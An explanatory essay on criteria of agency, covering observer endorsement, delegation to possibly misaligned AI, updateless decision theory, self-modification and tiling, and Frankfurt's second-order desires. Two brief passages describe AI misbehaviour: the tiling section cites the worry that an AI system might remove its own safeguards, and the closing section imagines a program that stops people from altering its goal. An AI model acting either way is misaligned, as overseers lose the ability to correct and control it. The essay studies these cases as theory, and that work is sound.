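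Suppose a bet on rain wins 45 or loses 55. The observer, who gives rain a probability of 0.5, would decline it. The forecaster would accept it on the first three days, for an average gain of (45 + 45 − 55 + 0)/4 = 8.75 over the four days. An observer who could hear the forecast before deciding would accept only on the first day, for an average gain of 45/4 = 11.25. The observer therefore does better by letting the forecaster decide than by deciding without the forecast, and does best by hearing the forecast and then deciding. If the observer had endorsed the forecasts, hearing them first would have been no better than letting the forecaster decide. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that total trust restricted to a question is always equivalent to being willing to hand over the decisions on that question, but they have proved only that anyone willing to hand over those decisions must have restricted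 total trust.

### When the candidate wants something else

All of this assumes that the candidate uses the observer's utilities. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* to ask when people should delegate decisions to AI systems. (Benjamin Levinstein co-wrote both papers, so this work extends the theory rather than independently testing it.) They consider total trust rare in practice even when values are shared. They prove that when values may differ, an observer willing to delegate every decision must agree with the candidate almost completely. Whenever the observer, with full knowledge of the candidate's beliefs and utilities, would prefer one act to another, the candidate must prefer it too. The proof assumes that the candidate knows its own beliefs and utilities and that the range of decisions is rich enough.

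Delegating a narrower range of decisions requires much less agreement. People hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advice is worth more than the fee. Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent faces different problems, because it has options that the person delegating lacks. It can therefore be worth hiring an agent with somewhat different values. It can also be unwise to hire one whose judgement we trust completely, if its abilities would lead it into worse situations.

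Given the theorem about differing values, "I would let it decide for me" can't be the criterion of agency. Like absolute endorsement, it excludes a chess opponent. We would have to name the candidate's goal, as Demski does, and ask whether we would let the candidate choose *if we had that goal*. This version would accept the self-doubting map-reader and the slightly miscalibrated forecaster, whom endorsement can reject. It would also accept everything that endorsement accepts, including the boulder whose "goal" is to go wherever it goes, so it doesn't help us choose the utility function.

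Total trust also requires the candidate to have expectations that an observer can read, because the inequality refers to the candidate's expectation of every quantity. Many candidates can't meet this requirement. If an ant turns left at a fork, we could copy its choice, but it is much harder to say how many crumbs it expects to find there.

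## Weak agents left out and instruments let in

Copying the ant makes sense only if we don't already know where the crumbs are. Someone who can see them would go straight to them whatever the ant did, and so doesn't endorse the ant's choice. A reader of Demski's post raised the general problem. If Alice plays chess better than Bob, she won't adopt his moves, so she can't recognise him as an agent, even though Carol, who plays worse than Bob, would adopt them. Another reader objected to Demski's remark that we perceive agency when something does a thing better than we would. This reader was more competent than children at everything, but still considered them strongly agents.

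Demski replied that children often do fit the definition, because they surprise him in pursuit of their own goals. For cases where they don't, he suggested looking at them from a "smaller" perspective, that of an observer with less time, memory or data.

The point about surprise also covers some less skilled candidates, because they can know something the observer doesn't. A father may be much better than his daughter at searching a house but have no idea where she dropped her bear. If she heads for the garden, he should look there too. But the point doesn't help with chess, where both players can see the whole board, so there we need the smaller perspective.

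### A novice and two observers

Suppose a novice has three legal moves, and exactly one of them wins. In positions like this, she finds the winning move with probability 0.6 and plays each of the others with probability 0.2. Carol and Alice both know her record. Carol can't tell which move wins, so she gives each a probability of 1/3 of being the winning move. Alice has studied the position and gives 0.9 to capturing the knight and 0.05 to each of the other moves.

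The novice retreats her rook. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the novice would retreat the rook if that move were the winning one, then rescales the results:

| Winning move | Carol, before rescaling | Carol's posterior | Alice, before rescaling | Alice's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat the rook | 1/3 × 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.05 × 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Capture the knight | 1/3 × 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.82 |
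| Push the pawn | 1/3 × 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.05 |

Carol would retreat the rook too, and she would have copied either of the other moves for the same reason, so she endorses the novice. Alice would still capture the knight, so she doesn't endorse the novice.

More generally, suppose that the observer gives its favourite move a probability of *p*, the novice finds the winning move with probability *q*, and both spread the remaining probability evenly over the other two moves. When they disagree, the observer does better to copy the novice if

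(1 − p)/2 × q > p × (1 − q)/2

which simplifies to *q* > *p*. The observer therefore endorses exactly those candidates that find the right answer more often than it expects to find it alone.

Alice can adopt a more limited perspective herself. If she had only two seconds to look at the board, she might give her favourite move a probability of 0.5, and would then copy the novice. Demski suggests a mathematical version, in which the observer's distribution comes from a particular *complexity class*, a set of problems that a computer can solve within some limit on time or memory. A reader of his earlier essay on Vingean agency described a similar result for a definition based on program length, under which the same system can look like an agent to an observer with few computing resources but not to one with plenty.

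This weakening has to be selective because Carol's calculation uses the novice's success rate. Alice has to forget which move wins but remember how often the novice finds it. Demski criticised Yudkowsky's measure for requiring similar forgetting. The problem is smaller here because Alice doesn't need to identify the agent first, but somebody still has to decide how much she forgets, and that choice can change the verdict.

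### Ants and muscles

Demski says that ants have very little Vingean agency from his perspective, because he understands how they find the food in his house. But he can easily adopt a more naive perspective, in which ants "simply find the food", and he usually does because it takes less thought. He also considers whether agency in general might just be Vingean agency from *some* perspective.

Endorsement excludes ants less readily than this suggests, because it doesn't depend on whether the observer knows how they find food. Someone who has studied scent trails for twenty years would still follow a line of ants to find a leaking bag of sugar, unless they already knew where the bag was. Understanding the mechanism undermines endorsement only if it also lets the observer work out the answer.

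However, the definition "from some perspective" is too broad. Someone who believes that tea leaves reveal the future would endorse the tea leaves. We can exclude this case by allowing only observers who know less than we do and have no strange beliefs of their own.

The verdict also depends on how finely we divide the candidate's actions. A reader pointed out that when a child struggles to pick something up, an adult would probably do even worse if they had to choose the force for each muscle or the timing of each nerve signal. With 20 muscles and ten levels of force for each, there are 10²⁰ options at every instant. The adult would gladly copy the child's muscle movements, while still disagreeing with her about which hand to use. Dividing actions this finely lets us recognise the child as an agent without making the adult any weaker, but it also lets in many other things. For example, we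 would endorse a heart for the goal of pumping blood, because hardly anyone could time the contraction of its every fibre.

Abel and colleagues argue that any attribution of agency depends on a *reference frame*, a set of arbitrary commitments such as what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. For endorsement, the commitments would include the observer's strength and the list of options.

### A ball with the novice's record

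We adopt the readings of thermometers and the answers of calculators all the time. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) describes treating another person as a thermometer, that is, using their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. Belief endorsement is a precise version of this attitude, so it can't distinguish a friend who estimates the temperature from a thermometer on the wall.

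The restrictions that excluded the boulder don't exclude the thermometer. We can use its printed scale to translate the height of the liquid into a temperature. Its goal, accuracy, is simple, and we can name it in advance. Learning the reading also improves our own estimate. The same is true of the pocket calculator that finds a divisor of 8,051. This result is a problem for a criterion of agency, but it suits Demski's theory of meaning, since we do want to say that the reading is about the temperature.

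The ball is a harder case because it can match the novice exactly. Suppose a foggy field has three hollows and a gardener wants to dig a drain in the deepest. A ball released at a random spot ends up in the deepest hollow with probability 0.6, because that hollow has the widest slopes, and in each of the others with probability 0.2. These are the novice's numbers, so the calculation is the same. A gardener who can't see the ground should dig where the ball stopped, while one with a good map should ignore it. Demski notes that selection endorsement somewhat resembles Flint's idea of an optimizing system. If we don't know which states score highly, we may accept the state of the whole system as a plausible answer.

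So we can't admit the novice and exclude the ball by adjusting how much the observer knows about the answer. If we weaken the observer further to admit ants, we let in even more. The following success rates are invented, and each candidate faces a choice among three options:

| Candidate | Finds the best option | Endorsed if *p* = 0.9 | Endorsed if *p* = 0.5 | Endorsed if *p* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
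| Calculator | 0.99 | yes | yes | yes |
| Chess novice | 0.60 | no | yes | yes |
| Ball looking for the deepest hollow | 0.60 | no | yes | yes |
| Ant looking for food | 0.45 | no | no | yes |
| Twig drifting into the widest channel | 0.40 | no | no | yes |

An observer with no idea of the answer endorses anything that does better than chance.

One way to limit the weakening is to ask whether seeing agents everywhere still helps the observer predict things. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that it doesn't, because assuming an obscure intention behind everything predicts poorly. But the gardener who expects balls to seek the deepest hollow will be right 60% of the time instead of a third. That expectation is useful, so this limit doesn't exclude the ball.

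### Optimizers without beliefs

The reader who compared the drive to the airport with a mountain wearing down would say that the ball is an optimizer but not an agent. For this reader, an optimizer is any system that tends to move up some ordering of its states, and an agent is an optimizer with beliefs and reasoning. Erosion is an optimizer in this sense because it tends to make mountains lower, but it isn't an agent because it has no beliefs about their height.

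On this view, predicting a result without the steps in between isn't a sign of agency, because any good abstraction lets us do that. The reader didn't think this put endorsement in conflict with accounts of optimization, since the two work at different levels. Demski similarly thinks endorsement comes closer to describing when we *trust* an optimizer than when it optimizes well.

If we apply endorsement only to things with beliefs, we exclude the ball and the thermometer, but we then need a way to tell which things have beliefs. With a rule for that, we would already have much of what we wanted from a criterion of agency. Demski lists as an open question whether one could prove within his framework that capable agents have beliefs.

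### Requiring success at many tasks

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result outside Demski's framework. It considers a system that chooses an action based on a goal and everything that has happened so far. The simplest goals are to reach some state, either on the next step or eventually. A goal of *depth n* is a sequence of up to *n* of these simple goals to achieve in order, and a goal can also offer alternatives, as in "repair the machine or find an engineer". The system has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

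The theorem assumes that the surroundings have finitely many states, that the system can see which state they are in, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities don't change. Let P be the probability that a particular action leads from one state to another. An observer who knows the system's policy can then estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

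When the mouse on ice chooses a side, the probability P that it lands there is 0.75. To estimate P, we offer the mouse two incompatible sub-goals and see which it pursues. For example, we could ask it either to land on the right more than 70 times in 100 attempts at going right, or to do so at most 70 times. A competent mouse picks the more likely alternative, so we can infer from its choices how slippery the floor is. If the mouse had a failure rate of 0.1 for goals up to depth 11, we could estimate P to within about 0.20. At depth 101, the error would be at most 0.065.

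At depth 1 the formula gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues also prove that we can learn nothing about these probabilities from even a perfect policy for goals that must be achieved in the very next step. This helps exclude the calculator, which gets more sums right than anyone could list and so would pass a test that only required success at many tasks. It finishes each sum with a single answer, whereas the theorem requires a series of actions that change the surroundings. The ball and the thermometer are easier to exclude, since we can't give them different goals.

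But as a criterion of agency, this requirement would exclude many of the weak agents we were trying to admit. We can't give an ant a list of 100 sub-goals, and a chess program pursues only one goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to systems that see only part of their surroundings and act partly at random, but those systems still have to be good at many goals. The original theorem also shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the world, not that the system consults such a model, which is closer to what we usually mean by having beliefs.

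### Adding a second test

We could instead keep a weak observer for endorsement and exclude the instruments with a second test, such as requiring that a goal predict the candidate's behaviour better than a mechanism does. But as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge, the result depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently it can apply each explanation. The gardener in the fog may know too little about the slopes to use a mechanical explanation of the ball. We could use an ignorant observer for endorsement and a well-informed one for prediction, but the well-informed observer may also have a good mechanical explanation of the ant.

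The causal test of Kenton and colleagues looks more promising, because the novice would play differently if the rules changed, while the ball would still roll downhill if we wanted a drain on the highest ground. The causal test can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that fears it, but endorsement would, because an observer looking for cheese would follow only the mouse that wants it. The combined test will still exclude the ant if evolution has fixed its foraging habits, because it won't change them when they stop leading to food.

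## Judging a candidate from a fixed prior

Suppose a candidate glances at a tossed coin and names the right side 80% of the time. An observer who has already seen the coin land heads will say heads whatever the candidate says, so she doesn't endorse its guess. Before she looked, she gave heads a probability of 0.5. If she had heard the candidate say "tails" then, she would have given tails a probability of 0.8 and guessed tails too. The candidate's eyesight is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the distribution used in the formula.

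If observers always use their latest beliefs, a candidate can stop being an agent because the observer looked at a coin. Demski suggests that the observer should probably use her prior instead. His argument considers which candidates would do well under endorsement. An agent is *updateless* if it follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, whatever it has since observed. Because the observer evaluates every choice by its expected utility under one distribution, Demski infers that a candidate will look more like an agent if it is updateless, and less like one if its observations lead it to depart from the best policy. It then makes sense for the observer to judge from her prior too.

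An updateless agent can still use evidence. "Look at the coin and say what you see" is a policy, and under the prior it succeeds with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for "always say heads". In most problems, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and an agent that follows the best policy under its prior do exactly the same things. They act differently only when what an agent would do in one situation affects what happens to it in another.

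The observer's prior has to be what she believed when she knew the rules of the problem but not how the coin had landed. It can't be what she believed at birth, because she also had to learn that the candidate is right 80% of the time. Someone therefore has to choose which knowledge the prior includes. Going back to a prior also doesn't solve the case of the chess novice. Alice found the winning move by calculation, and an ideal prior already contains every mathematical truth, so admitting the novice still requires an observer with limited resources.

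### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, is the standard example of the two kinds of agent choosing differently. Omega, a being that can predict you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. Omega explains all this, then tells you that the coin landed heads.

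| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expectation under the prior | Expectation after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Given these two options, an observer who judges from her prior would choose to pay, so she agrees with a candidate that pays and disagrees with one that refuses. If she instead uses her beliefs after heads, she agrees with the candidate that refuses and disagrees with the one that pays.

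The observer learns nothing from the candidate's choice here, because she knows the rules and would pay anyway, so a candidate that is certain to pay passes as trivially as the door that had rusted shut. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe a variation in which the candidate can know more than she does. The coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and Omega first shows you some demonstration tosses. On heads, Omega asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads after the same demonstration. The best policy is to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten tosses, for example, that probability is 11/12, so you should refuse. An observer who missed the demonstration would pay if she decided alone, but if she hears that a well-informed candidate refused, she should refuse too,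 so she can endorse the refusal even when judging from her prior.

In a second version, Omega pays out on tails with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, averaged over every demonstration you might have seen. It is then best to pay regardless of what the demonstration showed. Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent acts on a piece of evidence exactly when Omega takes that evidence into account in its prediction.

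### Why some people would refuse

The two most popular decision theories both recommend refusing to pay. In *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent picks the act with the best effects, and in *evidential decision theory* (EDT), it picks the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. Once you know the coin landed heads, paying costs $100 and gains nothing by either standard. Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which he proposed in 2009, recommends paying.

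The philosopher Will MacAskill rejects expected utility under the prior as a standard for comparing decision theories. In a passage that Demski quotes, he imagines choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. His prior was that he prefers avocado, but he has since tasted both and found evidence that he prefers hummus. It would be silly to order avocado just because his prior favored it.

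This would be a good objection if the options were the two sandwiches, but it fails if they are policies. Suppose his prior gave avocado a 0.6 probability of being his favourite, and he learns which he prefers by tasting both. The policy "order avocado" gets him the better sandwich with probability 0.6, and "order whichever tasted better" does so with probability 1. The prior therefore favours the second policy, which after this tasting means ordering hummus. Counterfactual mugging is harder to accept because no policy gets the $10,000 on tails without also paying on heads.

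Another response is that the two sides answer different questions, one about which policy is best to have and the other about which act is best now. Demski attributes a view like this to Daniel Herrmann and finds something similar in MacAskill. He argues against it in *Coherent Care* (2026), where he treats a decision problem as a test we can run on any decision procedure. A procedure takes a set of beliefs and options and returns an act. The problem takes the procedure, runs it as often as necessary, including in situations that Omega only imagines, and returns a result. We then compare how well different procedures do on average.

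One of his tests involves two transparent boxes. Omega always fills the small one with banknotes. According to *Coherent Care*, Omega fills the large one only if you would leave the small one behind on seeing the large one full. If the small box holds $1,000 and the large one holds $20,000 when filled, someone who follows CDT or EDT gets $1,000, because they would take both boxes if they saw both full, so Omega leaves the large one empty. Someone who follows UDT would leave the small box, so Omega fills the large one and they get $20,000.

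A test is unfair if it gives the procedure false beliefs, so Demski requires problems to be *calibrated*, meaning that the beliefs the procedure receives match what happens when we run it. One version of this condition concerns what happens given each observation, and he concludes that UDT is optimal on every problem that meets it. A stricter version forbids Omega from imagining an agent that wrongly believes the boxes are real, which leaves less room for UDT to do better. Demski prefers the first version because it is more general, though he can imagine concluding that the two are equally expressive. David Lewis, who defended CDT, would have rejected the requirement, since he wanted a theory that could also advise people who are somewhat mistaken about themselves.

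In *Coherent Care*, Demski also describes an agent in nature as many parts that share a purpose, such as a heart that pumps blood and teeth that suit the available food. These parts don't usually work against each other. But if you refuse to pay Omega, the version of you that sees heads saves $100 and costs the equally likely version that sees tails $10,000. If both versions are parts of one agent, they are working against each other.

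That is a reason to think the payer is more unified than the refuser, but it doesn't show that the refuser isn't an agent. A yes-or-no criterion that excluded the refuser would repeat the mistake of excluding everyone who falls for the Allais paradox. Demski claims only that refusing counts against a candidate. Such cases are also rare, because few beings can predict us well enough to set them up.

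### Universal intelligence

A fixed prior can also give a numerical score. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), measure how well a policy π would do across every set of surroundings that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward, between 0 and 1, of policy π in environment μ. The weights are a Solomonoff prior over environments, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ on a chosen reference machine. The score is the policy's expected reward under this prior.

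A miniature version has two levers and ten pulls, each of which can earn a reward of 0.1. One environment rewards only left pulls and has a 3-bit program, so its weight is 1/8. Another rewards only right pulls and has a 5-bit program, so its weight is 1/32. A learner pulls the left lever first and switches if it gets no reward.

- always left: 1/8 × 1 = 0.125
- always right: 1/32 × 1 ≈ 0.031
- learner: 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0.9 ≈ 0.153

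On a reference machine that swapped the two lengths, "always right" would beat "always left", but the learner would still score highest, at 0.144. This suggests that the choice of machine might not matter much for systems that learn.

On some machines, a third environment has a program just 1 bit long. In this environment, the first pull earns nothing, later left pulls all earn rewards, and a single right pull ends the rewards forever. "Always left" earns 0.9 there, for a total of 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.575. The learner gets nothing from its first pull, switches to the right and never earns anything, so its total stays at 0.153. By this measure, a brick hanging from the left lever would be far more intelligent than the learner, because its weight would always pull left.

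Jan Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which its score comes as close as we like to the highest possible. Their proof uses an environment in which any departure from the policy leads to permanent failure, much like the teleo-environments of McGregor and colleagues. A bad choice of machine does limited harm when a system only has to predict, because the data eventually correct it, but an agent that expects disaster if it ever pulls the right-hand lever won't collect the data that would correct that belief.

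Despite Leike and Hutter's result, people who agree on an ordinary reference machine can still use scores to compare policies in principle, although no program can calculate K in general. But the result does mean that the choice of prior is more than a technical detail and has to be settled first.

Universal intelligence also measures something other than agency. The rewards come from the environment, so a chess program gets a low score however single-mindedly it pursues checkmate. Counterfactual mugging can't arise, because each environment responds only to what the candidate actually does. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent with the highest possible score, can therefore update on everything it sees without lowering its score.

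### How rarely a random policy does as well

Vanessa Kosoy's measure does take account of a particular goal. Given a utility function and a prior over possible worlds, we calculate the expected utility of the candidate's policy, then ask how often a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well:

score = −log₂ P(a random policy has at least as high an expected utility)

This measure resembles Yudkowsky's optimization power, but it ranks policies instead of outcomes, so a candidate gets no credit for luck. Suppose a mouse sees a lamp in one of eight equally likely colours, four of which mean that food is on the left and four that it is on the right. A policy picks left or right for each colour, so there are 2⁸ = 256 policies, and we draw one uniformly at random. A mouse that reads every colour correctly has the only perfect policy, so it scores 8 bits. If it misreads one colour, 9 of the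 256 policies do at least as well (the perfect one and the eight with a single error, including its own), so it scores log₂(256/9) ≈ 4.8 bits. A mouse that always goes left scores 0.65 bits, even on a day when it happens to find the food.

In counterfactual mugging, if random policies pay half the time, a policy that pays scores 1 bit under the prior and one that refuses scores 0. If we used beliefs updated on the coin landing heads, these scores would be reversed.

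When the goal is unknown, Kosoy in effect subtracts the length of the utility function, in bits, from the score. This guards well against history functions. A function that rewards one arbitrary list of responses to the eight colours gives the policy that follows the list 8 bits, but writing the list down takes about 8 bits.

A rock is harder to exclude. "Stay still" is a short goal, and if we choose moves at random, hardly any policy stays still for all eight colours, so the rock scores highly. We can avoid this by drawing the random policies from a distribution that favours simple programs. Staying still is one of the simplest things a program can do, so policies that do as well as the rock are then not rare. But the score then depends on that distribution as well as the prior over worlds and the language in which we write the goals.

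### Trusting one's own later choices

You can also use an agent's prior to judge that agent's later choices. Before Omega tosses the coin, you should endorse your later belief about how it landed, since you will have been told. But if you follow CDT or EDT, you shouldn't endorse your later choice, because you want your later self to pay and know that it will refuse.

Self-trust about beliefs is the better understood of the two. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and co-authors, describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, and to improve these probabilities with more computation. The paper proves that such a reasoner's current expectation of a quantity roughly equals what it expects its later expectation to be. It also proves that if the reasoner supposes its later probability for a claim will be above some threshold,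 the probability it now gives the claim under that supposition is roughly at least the threshold. This has the same "at least" form as total trust.

Demski and colleagues look for similar results about choices. They treat an agent as a series of *agent-moments*, each making one decision. One moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them. They study this partly for safety reasons, because an AI system that wanted to remove its own safeguards might find a way.

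CDT doesn't tile, because a CDT agent that can rewrite itself before Omega makes its prediction expects to gain $4,950 by becoming an agent that pays. An updateless agent gains nothing from this rewrite because it would already pay.

To prove something general, Demski and colleagues distinguish ordinary actions from self-modifying ones, which force the agent to respond in a certain way to some later observation. They consider two versions of UDT, both due to Dai:

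- UDT 1.1 picks the whole policy with the highest expectation under the prior.
- UDT 1.0 picks one action at a time, choosing the response to the current observation that has the highest expectation under the prior.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can choose differently when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then tells it that this is the second time and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 picks green. Under UDT 1.0, if the agent believes that its other self presses red with probability *r*, green has an expected value of 10(1 − *r*) dollars and red 5*r* dollars, so it presses red whenever *r* is above 2/3.

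For UDT 1.1, tiling needs only the assumption of *fairness*, that the agent's results depend on how it behaves and not on how it came to behave that way. Any policy that involves self-modification then does exactly as well as one with the same behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, but the paper treats the result as unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision at once and so never has to trust its later self. The paper seeks a proof that allows for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do, as Bob can't predict Alice.

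Their main theorem does this for UDT 1.0, with five assumptions:

1. Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force further self-modifications.
2. Forcing a later action is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then taking it anyway.
3. The expected value of "I will do whatever is jointly best", given the best current action, is at least the value of the best pair of actions.
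4. The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
5. The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, but not what that self will choose.

The proof follows almost directly. By the second assumption, forcing a later action is no better than taking it voluntarily, and taking it voluntarily is no better than the best available pair of actions. By the third, the agent can expect to do at least that well if its later self picks its half of the best pair. By the fourth, the later self will pick that half just by choosing what looks best on its own, and by the fifth, the agent already expects this. So there is always an action that involves no self-modification and is at least as good.

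This improves on trusting only what one can predict, but it depends heavily on the third assumption, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof also needs an agent that assigns probabilities to its own expectations, which is hard to arrange without paradox. The theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so the agent may still be indifferent to it.

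The fourth assumption excludes situations like the one with the buttons. Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), grew out of a suggestion that Garrabrant made after hearing a talk on the theorems. According to Demski's notes on writing the paper (2025), the idea was to let separate instances of UDT communicate. This might help because an agent that could tell its other self "I pressed green" would have no trouble with the buttons. The earlier paper also has a special class of self-modifying actions that always work, while the new one allows for some chance that *any* action will disrupt the agent's reasoning. This is more realistic, since people can impair their later judgement without meaning to. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

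These theorems describe conditions under which an agent that judges from its prior has no reason to stop doing so, which supports part of Demski's inference. But they concern self-endorsement and assume the agent already has a utility function and a prior, so an outside observer can't use them to tell whether something is an agent.

### When the prior is mistaken

Almost everything so far assumes a sensible prior. This assumption is easy to overlook in counterfactual mugging because the problem description supplies the prior. *Coherent Care* acknowledges that UDT is more demanding than EDT or CDT. An agent needs only its current beliefs to follow EDT, and CDT adds only some causal information, but to follow UDT it also needs a prior that the problem may not provide. If the candidate's own prior gave heads a probability of 0.999, paying would be worth 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −$89.90,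 and the candidate would refuse. An observer who thought the coin was fair would disagree with this choice, even if the candidate was fully updateless.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives an example of how badly this can go. Suppose your prior gave a probability of 0.5 to your ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth, and the lizards there would reward you for having a policy of refusing counterfactual muggings on Earth. You are now on Earth and quite sure of it. Since both worlds had the same prior probability, you should still refuse Omega if the lizards' reward would have been worth more than $4,950 to you. Leike and Hutter's unlucky agent never tests its fear and so never finds out that it is groundless, but this agent still follows the lizards' preferred policy after finding out that there are no lizards.

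An agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar worlds, but a broad prior will contain many such lizards. An observer with a broad prior has the same problem. She may refuse to endorse sensible candidates because they would do badly in worlds she knows don't exist.

Even a reasonable prior can become hard to accept. In another of Demski's examples, Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, you would be getting $10,000 every week. The calculation under the prior never changes, so an updateless agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks, it has handed over $10,000 for the sake of a world it has always known isn't real. Demski suspects that many readers who would pay the first time would eventually stop, and that they would stop sooner if Omega used a digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin.

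Demski considers a rule called *eventual learning*, under which the agent is updateless about recent facts but eventually updates on all of them. Such an agent would eventually stop paying Omega and obeying the lizards. An obvious objection is that an agent that knows it will update later has a reason to modify itself now so that it won't. In 2024, Demski could reply that nobody had proved that a fully updateless agent would leave itself unmodified either. *Understanding Trust* has since proved that it would, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the agent is confident in its own later choices, and an agent with a foolish prior might well modify itself out of ignorance.

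Demski also tries treating the two possible outcomes of the toss as parties to a bargain. You start with $500, and Omega will ask for $100 up to five times. The product of your final wealth in the two cases is highest if you pay twice, at 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000. Paying three times gives 6,100,000, and paying five times gives 0. He calls this a toy analysis, but it matches the common feeling that you should help the other branch a few times but not forever.

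The most promising answer is *open-minded updatelessness*, in which the agent follows the best policy under its prior but can revise that prior. To motivate this, Demski imagines that we want to build an AI system that makes updateless decisions from the human prior. We have narrowed that prior down to two candidates, and the system will be able to work out which is right. If it stayed updateless about this question, it would have to compromise between the two forever, and the compromise might be disastrous by the standards of the correct one. We would want it to find the right prior and use it. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because we are still working out which prior we ought to have.

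This answer needs a rule for when to revise, since an agent that changed its prior after every observation would just be updating. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the idea's originators gives two occasions for revision: becoming aware of a possibility one had never considered, and reflecting on the principles for setting priors. Seeing a coin land heads is neither, so an open-minded observer could still endorse the candidate that is right 80% of the time. If she realised that the candidate might be looking at a different coin, she would have to revise her prior and judge the candidate again.

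## Whether one criterion can cover humans and every other system

An observer who revises her prior is questioning her own standards of judgement. People also question their own desires. Someone who craves a cigarette may wish to be free of the craving, but we have no reason to think that an ant evaluates its taste for sugar. A criterion for agency that requires this ability will exclude almost everything except humans, while one broad enough to include ants and companies may miss what matters most about people.

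### Wanting to want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes *first-order* desires, which are desires to do something, from *second-order* desires, which are desires about which desires to have. He describes a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in people who want a particular desire to move them to act. He calls this a *second-order volition* and considers it essential to being a person. He calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a *wanton*.

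Frankfurt compares two people who have the same physical addiction and always end up taking the drug. One hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The other, a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. A wanton can still be highly rational, for example in planning how to get the drug. Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded.

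Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons. He still calls wantons agents, so his account is a criterion of personhood. As a criterion of agency, it would be seriously mistaken. Even for personhood, a sharp line fits children badly. Strawson describes the treatment of a young child as a constantly shifting compromise between managing the child and holding it responsible, because the child is only gradually becoming capable of responsibility.

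A person with a second-order volition approves of one of their own motives. This self-endorsement is independent of an observer's endorsement. An observer who wants to buy the drug but doesn't know the city would go to the street either addict chose if she learned which street it was. She therefore endorses both addicts' choices for the goal of getting the drug, even though the unwilling addict disapproves of his own motive. A gambler may be entirely happy with his passion for a worthless betting system, but an observer who knows the odds wouldn't copy his bets to make money.

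Frankfurt thinks members of other species could in principle be persons, because his concept of a person doesn't depend on biology. The rock and the thermostat clearly don't qualify, and neither does a chess program that compares moves but not goals. A company is a better candidate, if we can credit it with desires at all. Suppose its sales staff want to ship a product early, its engineers want to keep testing, and its board wants the engineers' concerns to decide. If the product ships early, the company resembles the unwilling addict.

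Some computer programs might also qualify, because Frankfurt puts no restriction on the grounds for a second-order volition. Suppose a program stops people from altering its goal because an altered program would do less to achieve the present one. The program prefers to be moved by its present goal, which seems to be all that the definition requires, although it has never evaluated whether that goal is good. Charles Taylor's stricter test requires judging a desire in itself, for example as base or cowardly, whatever it competes with. The program doesn't meet this test because it only weighs desires against one another.

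### The regress

If a second-order volition is just another desire, it isn't obvious why it should be any more the person's own than a first-order desire is. Gary Watson asks whether someone could be a wanton about their second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. A third-order desire wouldn't help, since the person might not care about that one either.

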